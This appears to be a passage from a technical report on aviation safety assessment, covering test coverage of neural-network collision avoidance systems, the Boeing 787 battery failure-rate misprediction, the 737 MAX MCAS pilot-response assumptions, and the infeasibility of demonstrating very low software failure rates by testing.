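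The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals of 4.76 and 222.83 MiB with the 4,096 MiB that a purely table-based ACAS X would need, but they compressed much smaller tables. Their system returns only an advisory, without the scores, so a plain list with one byte for each grid point would do the same job. That list would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, in both cases less than the networks and safety net together. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more efficient storage would reduce the VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list but larger than one that packed two advisories into each byte. The full ACAS X tables are far larger, and these results don't show how well the method would compress them.

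The guarantee holds only at grid points, and real aircraft are rarely exactly at one. Between points, the original system interpolates while the safety net rounds to the nearest point, so the two can give different advisories. Even at grid points, matching the table proves only that the system copies it faithfully, including any poor advisories.

The 97.77 per cent is a share of grid points, not of encounters. The VerticalCAS network is wrong at the other 2.23 per cent. If real encounters passed through those points ten times as often as an even spread would suggest, the network would be wrong about 22 per cent of the time without its safety net.

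### Covering the operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions in which a machine-learning component is designed to work. Under draft European guidance, developers should show that their tests cover the whole ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to measure this coverage and try it on VerticalCAS.

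They divide each input into bins: 100 for the altitude difference, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the time until closest approach and 9 for the previous advisory. This gives 55,296,000 combinations. They then merge all the bins for the previous advisory into one, and do the same for the other aircraft's vertical speed, which was fixed in their simulations. That leaves 192,000 combinations.

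Next, they remove combinations that they consider irrelevant. If closest approach is τ seconds away and the aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute (53 feet per second), the altitude difference can still shrink to 100 feet only if it is now at most

100 + 53τ feet.

With 10 seconds left, for example, they ignore differences above about 630 feet. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. This leaves 76,416 combinations.

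The test data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36 per cent) and 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 (2.62 per cent). The low coverage is unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the domain. The useful output is the list of missing combinations, which developers can turn into new tests.

Some of the reductions are open to question. The 2024 verification paper found an error that occurred after a particular previous advisory, and a test that merges all previous advisories could easily miss it. Aircraft that are moving apart are also not necessarily safe, since a wrong advisory could turn one back towards the other. Without the reductions, the data would cover at most about 0.1 per cent of the original 55 million combinations.

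A test set can also fill every bin in unrealistic proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore compare the distribution of each input in the data with a target distribution. They use two measures, both of which are zero for a perfect match. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) ÷ Q(x)],

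where P(x) is the target share of bin x and Q(x) is its share in the data. It rises sharply when bins that should contain data are empty. Cramér's V measures the overall size of the mismatch and is less sensitive to empty bins.

| Input | Target distribution | Bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS: altitude difference | Bell curve | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
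| VerticalCAS: own vertical speed | Bell curve | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| VerticalCAS: time to closest approach | Even | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS: relative heading | Even | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

The researchers had first tried the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution. With so many rows, even tiny deviations were statistically significant, so the test rejected the almost perfect fit for time to closest approach.

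The verdicts depend on the targets, which the researchers chose from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions because operational data were not readily available. They acknowledge that the altitude difference failed partly because their bell curve was too broad, since real encounters cluster around small differences. The method also examines each input separately, so a data set could match every target and still contain no encounters that combine a small altitude difference with a high closing speed. The other DLR method would detect the missing combination but does not measure how often combinations occur. An encounter model built from radar data describes both which combinations occur and how often.

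### Coverage and the probability of failure

Full coverage would not give a failure rate. Suppose that a developer ran one test in each of the 76,416 combinations and the network passed them all, but that it gave a dangerous advisory in half of the situations within one combination. A single test would miss this fault half the time. If 1 per cent of real encounters fell into that combination, spread evenly across its situations, the network would fail in 1 encounter out of 200 despite 100 per cent coverage. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, because it shows only that someone tested a region, not that the system behaves correctly throughout it.

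A simulation can estimate the risk ratio well without testing most combinations, as long as the untested ones are rare in real traffic. If the encounter model underestimates how common they are, the estimate will be too low. A coverage test would at least identify them, because it lists untested combinations regardless of their assumed frequency.

The DLR papers do not report a risk ratio for their networks. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) had already sought probabilistic guarantees for networks based on VerticalCAS. Such guarantees require assumptions about how both aircraft will move. A developer could also run a network with its safety net, including the rounding to grid points, on the same modelled encounters as TCAS and count the NMACs.

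## The Boeing 787 battery: a predicted rate against service experience

Rates taken from simulated landings or encounters are usually too low for airline service to confirm or contradict, but the rate Boeing predicted for the 787's lithium-ion batteries could be checked against service. A battery cell vents when pressure inside bursts its safety disc and releases gas and electrolyte. Boeing predicted that this would happen about once in ten million flight hours, but it happened twice before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours.

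The first event was in Boston on 7 January 2013, aboard a Japan Airlines 787 that had flown only 169 hours. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin after the passengers had left. A mechanic then found flames about 3 inches (8 cm) high at the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed as the aircraft climbed over Japan. The crew landed at Takamatsu, and four of the 137 people on board were slightly injured in the evacuation, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014). The FAA grounded US 787s the same day, and authorities elsewhere did the same.

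Both batteries were the same model, with eight cells in an aluminium case. Boeing had hired the French company Thales to design this part of the electrical system, and Thales had hired GS Yuasa of Kyoto to make the batteries. The two boards concluded that one cell in each battery had short-circuited internally, though the Japanese board called this only probable for Takamatsu. The cell went into thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reactions that produce it, and the runaway spread to neighbouring cells.

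### Where the prediction came from

Boeing's September 2009 safety assessment classed venting with fire as catastrophic (a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour) and venting with smoke but no fire as hazardous (10⁻⁷). Boeing believed that only overcharging could cause a fire, so it required protections that would make overcharging extremely improbable. It listed internal short circuits among the causes of venting without fire.

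The 787's cells had no service history. GS Yuasa therefore used the record of about 14,000 large industrial cells with a similar structure, none of which had a reported failure. It calculated a failure rate from this record with a Poisson model, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. When there have been no failures in a total operating time T, the usual upper limit on the rate is

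rate = −ln(1 − C) ÷ T,

where C is the confidence level. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that GS Yuasa had used a confidence level of 60 per cent, which gives 0.92 ÷ T, and had then corrected for the size of the cells. The board thought 90 or 95 per cent would have been appropriate. At 95 per cent, the limit is 3.0 ÷ T, or 3.3 times as high.

If the prediction of 10⁻⁷ applied to a battery of eight cells, and the size correction was small, T was about 73 million cell-hours. This equals about seven months of continuous use for each of the 14,000 cells, a plausible amount of service. The NTSB accepted that the method was normal practice for parts made by a controlled process and used under similar stresses.

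The industrial record did not include two battery failures during the 787's development. In November 2006, a development battery caught fire while a supplier was charging it for a test. In July 2009, two months before the date of the safety assessment, a cell vented during a test of the whole electrical system. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit both times. The electrical conditions were abnormal, and GS Yuasa and Thales changed the design after each failure. Those were reasons to discount the failures, but both occurred in 787 batteries rather than industrial cells.

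### Two events in 52,000 hours

At the predicted rate, the expected number of ventings in 52,000 flight hours is m = 52,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.0052. The Poisson probability of two or more is

P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m) ≈ m² ÷ 2 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 74,000. More generous readings of the prediction raise this probability but leave it small.

| Reading of the predicted rate | Expected ventings | Chance of two or more |
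|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ per aircraft | 0.0052 | 1 in 74,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ per battery, with two batteries per aircraft | 0.010 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per aircraft (95 per cent confidence) | 0.017 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ per cell, with 16 cells per aircraft | 0.083 | 1 in 300 |

An aircraft has many predicted failure rates, and people notice the one that turns out worst, but that probably doesn't explain the battery's record. Even if Boeing had made a hundred such predictions and all were correct, the chance that service experience would contradict at least one this badly is only about 1 in 740.

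The observed rate was about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, roughly 400 times the prediction. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two events, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Even the lower end is almost 50 times the prediction. The FAA's tolerance of a factor of three and a stricter confidence level would together explain only a tenfold difference.

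The rest of the gap probably comes from the model's main premise, that the 787's cells would fail as rarely as the industrial ones. If the industrial cells had vented as often per hour as the 787's did per flight hour, 73 million cell-hours would have produced about 175 ventings. Including the hours that the 787s spent on the ground would make this number several times smaller, but still far from zero. More industrial data of the same kind would have made the prediction more precise but not more accurate.

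### Data from another environment

GS Yuasa argued that a cell's failure rate depends more on its mechanical design and manufacture than on its materials. It acknowledged that the two kinds of cell differed somewhat in chemistry, but said this could change the effect of a failure, not its probability. The argument does not cover how the cells are used. Cells in an aircraft go through repeated changes of altitude, and those in the auxiliary power unit's battery must also deliver very large currents to start the unit. The NTSB found no documented comparison of the two environments or of the loads on the cells.

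The investigators could not establish what had started the short circuits. The NTSB found that GS Yuasa's manufacturing process could leave wrinkles or metal particles inside a cell, and that inspections could miss them. In comments attached to the NTSB's report, the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) objected that nobody had shown the wrinkles to be harmful.

Cold may also have contributed to the failures. Both aircraft were based in Tokyo, which had the coldest winters of any 787 base, and so was a third aircraft, whose battery failed in January 2014. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought that charging cold cells had probably deposited lithium metal inside them, but that these deposits were unlikely to have caused a short circuit by themselves. If cold did contribute, the observed rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ is an average over warm and cold bases, and the specific risk in a Tokyo winter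 was higher.

Like the failure rate, the battery's temperature limit and the FAA's special conditions were borrowed from elsewhere. Boeing set the maximum operating temperature at 70 °C, the same as for the nickel-cadmium batteries in its other aircraft. In tests for the NTSB, fully charged cells began to heat themselves at about 62 °C, although the BEA said the instrument could not reliably detect self-heating below 85 °C. The FAA's nine special conditions for the 787's batteries were the same as those for the Airbus A380's emergency-light batteries, which had a different configuration and capacity.

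### The assumption that a short circuit would not spread

Boeing assumed that a short circuit would make one cell vent, without fire, and leave the other seven intact. The industrial cells provided no evidence for this because none had vented. Even many vented industrial cells would have been weak evidence, since how a failure spreads depends on the whole battery and its installation. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, the first cell to fail at Takamatsu swelled and touched a metal bar that braced the cells. A large current then flowed through the battery case, and the resulting electric arcs heated the neighbouring cells.

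Boeing relied on a November 2006 test in which GS Yuasa short-circuited one cell by driving a steel nail through it. The cell gave off smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. The battery was a preproduction unit, and its case was not electrically grounded, although it would be on the aircraft. The three companies told the NTSB that there had been other nail tests on batteries, but no records were available. After the two events, both boards repeated the experiment. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing company, carried out the American tests.

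| Nail test | Battery temperature at start | Case grounded | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | Near normal for flight | No | No |
| UL for the NTSB | 11–14 °C | Yes | No |
| UL for the NTSB | 70 °C | No | Yes, to all cells |
| Japanese board | 70 °C | Yes | Yes, four cells had vented when the test ended after 8 minutes |
| Japanese board | 30 °C | Yes | Yes, to all cells |
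| Japanese board | 30 °C | No | No |

The Japanese board blamed the missing ground wire for the misleading result in 2006, and its two tests at 30 °C support this. The NTSB also criticised the test temperature, and in UL's test of a hot battery, the failure spread without a ground wire. But this evidence is limited because each combination of temperature and grounding was tested only once. In the Japanese test at 70 °C, a spark from the test equipment started a fire within 15 seconds, which may have helped the failure to spread.

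UL's test of a cool battery is the strongest evidence that a single realistic test could have missed the problem. The battery had a ground wire and was at a normal temperature for flight, yet the failure did not spread, although the set-up left out some of the aircraft's other grounding paths. If GS Yuasa had added a ground wire in 2006 and tested one battery at that temperature, it might have reached the same wrong conclusion.

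A single test without spread shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance of spread is below 95 per cent. If short circuits occurred at 10⁻⁷ per hour and fires had to stay below 10⁻⁹, Boeing needed to show that fewer than one short circuit in a hundred would lead to a fire. Showing this by testing would have taken about 300 nail tests without a fire.

Even that would not have been enough, because a short circuit in one cell is a single failure, and no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic. In its assessment, Boeing found no single battery failure that would be catastrophic, but only because it assumed that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to others.

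The assessment did not state this assumption, and reviewers at Boeing and the FAA did not notice the omission. Boeing proposed leaving the nail test out of the certification programme, and the FAA agreed. *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, says that the failure modes and effects analysis was inadequate in its "E" (effects) part.

### Containing the failure

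Boeing's redesign made short circuits less likely by narrowing the range of operating voltages, improving the drainage of condensation and tightening manufacturing tests. It also added insulation between the cells to keep a failure from spreading. The largest change was a sealed stainless steel enclosure around each battery. If cells vent, a disc in the enclosure bursts and a titanium duct carries the heat and gas out of the aircraft. The FAA made the changes mandatory in April 2013, and the 787 returned to service. The special conditions had not required protection against the failure of a whole battery.

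The enclosure makes the aircraft's safety depend much less on how often cells vent or whether the failure spreads. If cells vent at 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and dangerous fires must stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the enclosure must fail no more than once in 40,000 ventings. No test programme could demonstrate that, but a battery holds a limited amount of energy, so engineers can design and test the enclosure for the worst case, in which all eight cells fail.

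After the redesign, a cell vented on 14 January 2014 in the main battery of a 787 parked at Narita, near Tokyo. The other seven cells kept a normal voltage, and the escaped electrolyte went overboard. The fleet had by then flown about 250,000 hours, roughly 200,000 of them since the earlier events, so the rate over that period was about 5 × 10⁻⁶ ventings per hour. That is an eighth of the earlier rate but still 50 times the original prediction.

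The apparent improvement could be chance. If the redesign had not changed the rate, there would still be an 11 per cent probability that at least two of the three ventings would fall in the first 52,000 hours. One event also does not show that the new insulation stops a failure from spreading, because failures did not always spread in the old batteries either.

The enclosure also cannot replace the power lost when a battery fails. In tests by Boeing and the Japan Transport Safety Board, the switch that connects the battery to the aircraft repeatedly opened after a cell vented, although it was designed to open only for other faults. The main battery is a backup for when several other power sources have failed, so the board asked the FAA to reassess the risk of losing its power.

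### Recommendations and responses

The NTSB attributed the Boston fire to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and to the FAA's failure to notice this. It recommended that the FAA require applicants to discuss their key assumptions at certification planning meetings, and that Boeing change how it validates the conclusions of its safety assessments for new technology. The FAA's current guidance on justifying assumptions responds to another of these recommendations. The NTSB had already asked for a test that forces one cell into thermal runaway under the most severe conditions, with the battery installed as it is on the aircraft. The Japan Transport Safety Board asked the FAA to review the estimated failure rate and to have manufacturers test equipment under conditions that simulate actual flight.

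Boeing agreed that a short circuit had led to the Boston fire, according to the news report *Design flaws led to 2013 lithium ion battery fire in Boeing 787*. Boeing said in a statement quoted by Airport Technology that it remained confident in the improved battery system and the aircraft's safety. At a hearing in April 2013, a Boeing representative had defended the original tests as "state of the art". In March 2014, a joint FAA and Boeing team concluded that the 787 "met its intended safety level". The original battery did not meet its own limit of 10⁻⁷, though the team's conclusion may be fair for the aircraft as a whole.

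In August 2014, the FAA told the NTSB that it was working with an industry committee to add a single-cell runaway test to the standard for rechargeable lithium batteries. Until the new standard was ready, the FAA would set acceptable tests for each new design. It was also checking whether batteries it had already approved needed further tests. The NTSB considered the response acceptable but worried that a standard for the battery alone might not cover the effects of installing it in the aircraft.

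## The Boeing 737 MAX: assumed pilot response and the required rate

Boeing mispredicted the failure rate of the 787's battery, but its more serious mistake on the 737 MAX was about the failure rate the design was allowed to have. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a particular fault within seconds, so the fault counted as fairly mild and the rules allowed it to happen fairly often.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to raise the nose at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If a sensor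 showed a high angle while the crew was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but it acted again five seconds later if the reading was still high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false high reading.

### From reaction time to redundancy

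Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about pilots, based on FAA rules and guidance. Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls. Doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength. They would immediately trim away any heavy control forces, and they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

The assumed reaction time comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the work of a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. It allowed one second to recognise the fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

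0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. It therefore classed a false activation in normal flight as major. The table shows how much depended on that judgement.

| Assumed outcome of a false activation | Severity class | Permitted rate per flight hour | May a single sensor failure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew corrects it with some extra work | Major | 10⁻⁵ | Yes, if such failures are rare enough |
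| Crew is too overloaded to rely on | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Yes, if they are 100 times rarer |
| Crew loses control | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | No |

The major classification did not require a second sensor. Unlike the European version, the American version of 25.1309 that applied to the MAX did not explicitly ban catastrophic single failures, but a separate American rule on flight controls required the aircraft to survive any single failure. In its safety analysis of the stabiliser system, released by the FAA (2022), Boeing concluded that the aircraft would meet this requirement without exceptional skill or strength from the pilot. Whether the design passed the single-failure test therefore also depended on the assumed pilot response.

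The review panel doubted that Boeing had reasoned in this order. It thought the hazard assessments described an existing design instead of shaping it. Even so, a catastrophic classification would have ruled out the single sensor.

The major classification also implies a limit on how often crews may lose control after a false activation. The rate of catastrophe is the rate of false activations multiplied by the share of crews that lose control. If false activations occur at the permitted 10⁻⁵ per hour, the rate of catastrophe stays within 10⁻⁹ per hour only if no more than one crew in 10,000 loses control. Boeing did not have to state or defend such a figure, because the classification treated a correct response as certain.

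Boeing also identified a hazardous MCAS failure, with a limit of 10⁻⁷. To meet it, Boeing multiplied the system's failure probability by 10⁻³, the assumed probability that the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions. This allowed the system itself a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, which is looser than the limit for the major condition. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the 10⁻³ came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation.

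### Where the four seconds came from

FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait three seconds after recognising a fault before they begin to recover. The delay makes the test harder, but Boeing used it to predict how soon airline pilots would act. Unlike test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do about it, airline pilots on an ordinary flight do not expect a fault.

The panel found no studies that supported the times in the guidance. The three-second figure dated back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected. FAA studies of general aviation pilots recorded delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes, although those pilots fly different aircraft and have different training. Collision avoidance simulations also assume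 a standard pilot, but that pilot takes five seconds to respond and has an explicit instruction to follow.

In the accidents, the first activations lasted nine or ten seconds, long enough to move the stabiliser by about 2.5 degrees, more than twice what Boeing had assumed. MCAS also activated repeatedly. Boeing considered several activations no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully restore the trim after each. If a crew reversed only 2 degrees of every 2.5-degree movement, the aircraft would be 2 degrees out of trim after four activations. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few.

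### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested its assumptions about pilot response in an engineering simulator, moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and watching how pilots responded. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column become heavier and noticed the nose drop.

On both accident flights, a false sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and made the two sides of the cockpit show different speeds and altitudes, which set off further alerts. All this had started before MCAS first moved the stabiliser. Boeing told the NTSB that it had tested the response to a false MCAS activation regardless of its cause, so it did not simulate a failed sensor or the warnings that come with one.

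The probability that a crew will respond correctly depends on what caused the false activation, so the share of crews that fail is an average over causes, just as a failure rate is an average over flight conditions. Boeing's test could represent a computer fault that only moved the stabiliser, but not a failed sensor, which caused the false activations on both accident flights. The crew was the backup for the sensor, but the same failure that required the crew to act also distracted them. This is a common-cause failure, which analysts would have had to consider if the backup had been a second computer.

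The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's test pilots did not represent the airline pilots who would fly the MAX. Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the previous 737 model, but some airlines had never owned a 737, and the Ethiopian first officer had gone straight to the MAX. Pilots could not have learned about MCAS from the crew manual, because Boeing had removed the description from the draft.

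The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. One slow response is little evidence of how the average pilot would perform, but it is strong evidence against treating a correct response as certain.

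Boeing missed the danger in its analysis of combined failures for a different reason. It examined only what it considered the worst case for the sensors, in which one stopped working and the other gave a false reading. That combination was catastrophic but extremely improbable, so Boeing accepted it. It did not analyse a false reading from one sensor alone, which is far more likely, and it did not revise the analysis after adding MCAS.

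Boeing also changed MCAS during development, extending it in 2016 from high speeds to low speeds as well. The NTSB reports that pilots then reassessed the hazards in a simulator and left the classification unchanged. The panel, however, found no documented safety analysis of any software version after the one that covered only high speeds.

### The FAA's estimate after the first accident

Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA issued a directive telling crews how to recognise the fault and switch off the electric trim. On 3 December 2018, it finished calculating the remaining risk. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that the FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, with one crew in 100 failing to respond correctly. The FAA expected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing never corrected MCAS, even with the directive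 in force. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) adds that the FAA assumed the other 99 crews would react within ten seconds, longer than the four seconds used in certification.

If the FAA multiplied the number of false activations by the share of crews that fail, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 false activations. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would fly 4.3 × 10⁸ hours in total, so there would be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ false activations per hour. Under this method, the expected number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews that fail.

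| Share of crews that fail | Expected crashes over the life of the fleet | Crashes per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 100 (FAA) | 15 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

In every row, the equipment's failure rate is well below the limit of 10⁻⁵ for a major failure condition. But with the FAA's figure for crews, the aircraft's crash rate would be 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

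The 1 in 100 figure had little basis. In The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, recalls needing such a number for a similar analysis of another problem. The FAA pilots he consulted gave hugely varying estimates, so he chose 1 in 100 as a reasonable middle value. Jones says the method makes a qualitative judgement look quantitative.

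The committee called the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would succeed a gross overestimate, and what happened in the following months supports this view. Between the two accidents, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 and would have flown roughly 340,000 hours. At the implied rate, about 1.2 false activations would be expected in that time, close to the one that occurred on the Ethiopian flight. But if only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of a crash in those months would have been about 1 in 85. One accident is not enough to establish the true share of crews that would fail, but it suggests that 1 in 100 is much too low.

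The Ethiopian accident is also hard to classify in a calculation that counts crews as either responding or failing to respond. The crew switched off the electric trim, as the directive required, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. With the electric trim off, pilots have to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, and when the aircraft is badly out of trim, the force needed increases with speed. Shortly before the crash, the switches appear from the flight data to have been back on, and MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

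The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected by July 2019. The analysis predicted 15 crashes over 30 years, but the risk before July was much lower because the period was short and the fleet was still small. With an average of 400 aircraft flying for seven months, the same assumptions give about a 1 in 40 chance of a crash. If half of all crews failed to respond correctly, though, the expected number of crashes before July would be 1.2. The decision therefore depended on the assumed share of crews who would fail, which was the least certain number in the analysis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later suggested that, after a fatal accident, the FAA should tolerate only 10 to 25 per cent of the risk it normally accepts while a correction is under way.

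Earlier experience also gave reason to doubt that a directive would be enough. After a Helios Airways 737 crashed in 2005, the FAA required crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the cabin altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector was later aboard a major U.S. airline's 737 when the warning sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks.

### Credit for crew action

In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA says its 2024 circular on system safety carries out an instruction in section 115 of that law by emphasising that applicants must clearly document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. The circular's general requirement to justify assumptions also applies to these response times. The accompanying change to 25.1309 added an explicit ban on catastrophic single failures, which the American text had lacked.

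Applicants may still take credit for crew action. Because the FAA considers it infeasible to quantify crew error, a calculation in effect treats a credited action as certain. This seems inconsistent with the FAA's use of a 1 in 100 chance of crew error after the Lion Air accident, although a rough guess may be defensible when an agency has to decide how urgently to act on a known fault. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study found that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019 and asked the FAA to develop tools for validating assumptions about pilots. It also recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure.

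The argument for taking credit for pilot response is that pilots prevent many accidents. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Some failures, such as losing an engine on take-off, require a pilot's response in any practical design. Replacing that response with more automation would add new ways to fail. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's top safety official, defended the original approach by telling the House committee that "pilots are part of the system". A Boeing official had made the same argument to the American Airlines pilots' union in November 2018. The union's representatives replied that the pilots had not known MCAS was on the aircraft.

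That reply gives a condition for taking credit but not how much credit to take. Even well-informed crews sometimes fail, and a manufacturer could not show by testing that they fail rarely enough. At the implied rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ false activations per hour, keeping the rate of catastrophe below 10⁻⁹ per hour would require that no more than about one crew in 3,500 lose control. To demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence, Boeing would have had to surprise more than 10,000 crews in a realistic simulator without a failure.

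The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed a more practical check. For every major hazard that depends mainly on crew action, the FAA should ask whether the hazard could be catastrophic and whether the design needs more protection. The review also suggested testing what happens when pilots do not behave as assumed. Neither step requires an estimate of how often crews make mistakes.

More redundancy also makes a design less dependent on its crew. If comparing two sensors lowered the rate of false activation to 10⁻⁸ per hour, the rate of catastrophe would stay within 10⁻⁹ even if one crew in ten lost control. In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2022) lists issues including the single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, as well as the crew's response. For the redesigned system, Boeing produced the integrated safety assessment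 that the original had lacked. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the board accepted the final version, dated 25 August 2020.

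## Flight software: why no failure rate is assigned to it

Analysts can estimate how often a sensor like the one that gave MCAS false readings will fail. They do not assign a failure rate to the software that reads the sensor, because nobody knows how to show a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour before an aircraft enters service. The usual explanation is that software does not wear out, which is true, but it still fails at unpredictable times, so in principle it has a failure rate like any other part.

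### How software fails

A fault in a program is present from the first day, and the program fails when it receives an input that triggers the fault. Engineers call such failures "systematic" because the same input in the same circumstances will always make the program fail again. Nobody can predict when the outside world will next produce such an input, so Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls it misleading to conclude, as engineers sometimes do, that probability does not apply to systematic failures.

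Suppose that a share w(d) of all inputs are of kind d, and that f(d) is 1 if the program handles that input wrongly and 0 if it handles it correctly. The probability of failure on a random input is

p = Σ w(d) × f(d).

This is the same weighted average that gives the failure rate of an aircraft system across calm and stormy flights, except that for each input the probability of failure is either 0 or 1. The result is the share of inputs, weighted by the distribution w, that trigger a fault. Software engineers call w the operational profile. It is the sampling measure for software, and a program has no failure rate without it.

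A hypothetical navigation program gives a wrong position whenever the aircraft crosses the 180th meridian. Its failure rate is zero for an airline that flies only within Europe, and one failure every ten hours for an airline whose ten-hour flights all cross the Pacific.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, convert the probability per input into a probability per flight. If a program receives K inputs per hour, the chance that it fails at least once in t hours is

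P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp).

A digital flight control system typically handles at least ten inputs per second. To keep the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight below 10⁻⁹, it can mishandle at most one in 360 trillion inputs (p = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵). This calculation simplifies by treating inputs as independent, although readings a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same.

### How long a test would take

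The zero-failure bound that GS Yuasa used for the 787's battery cells also applies to software. If a program has a constant failure rate λ, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is 3.0. A tester who has seen no failures in T hours can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/T, or 99 per cent confident that it is below 4.6/T.

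Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95 per cent confidence requires 3 × 10⁹ hours of operation. A single copy of the system would take about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand copies running in parallel would take 340 years.

Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar calculation for a limit ten times stricter, 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight. They worked out how long a tester would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system exactly at that limit.

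| Copies on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

In software testing, the number of inputs matters, not the hours. A program that has to act only occasionally is therefore much easier to test, provided the tester can run it faster than real time. Butler and Finelli illustrated this for the same limit, with each test taking a tenth of a second.

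| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times per second | 1.1 million years |
| Once per minute | 1,900 years |
| Once per hour | 32 years |
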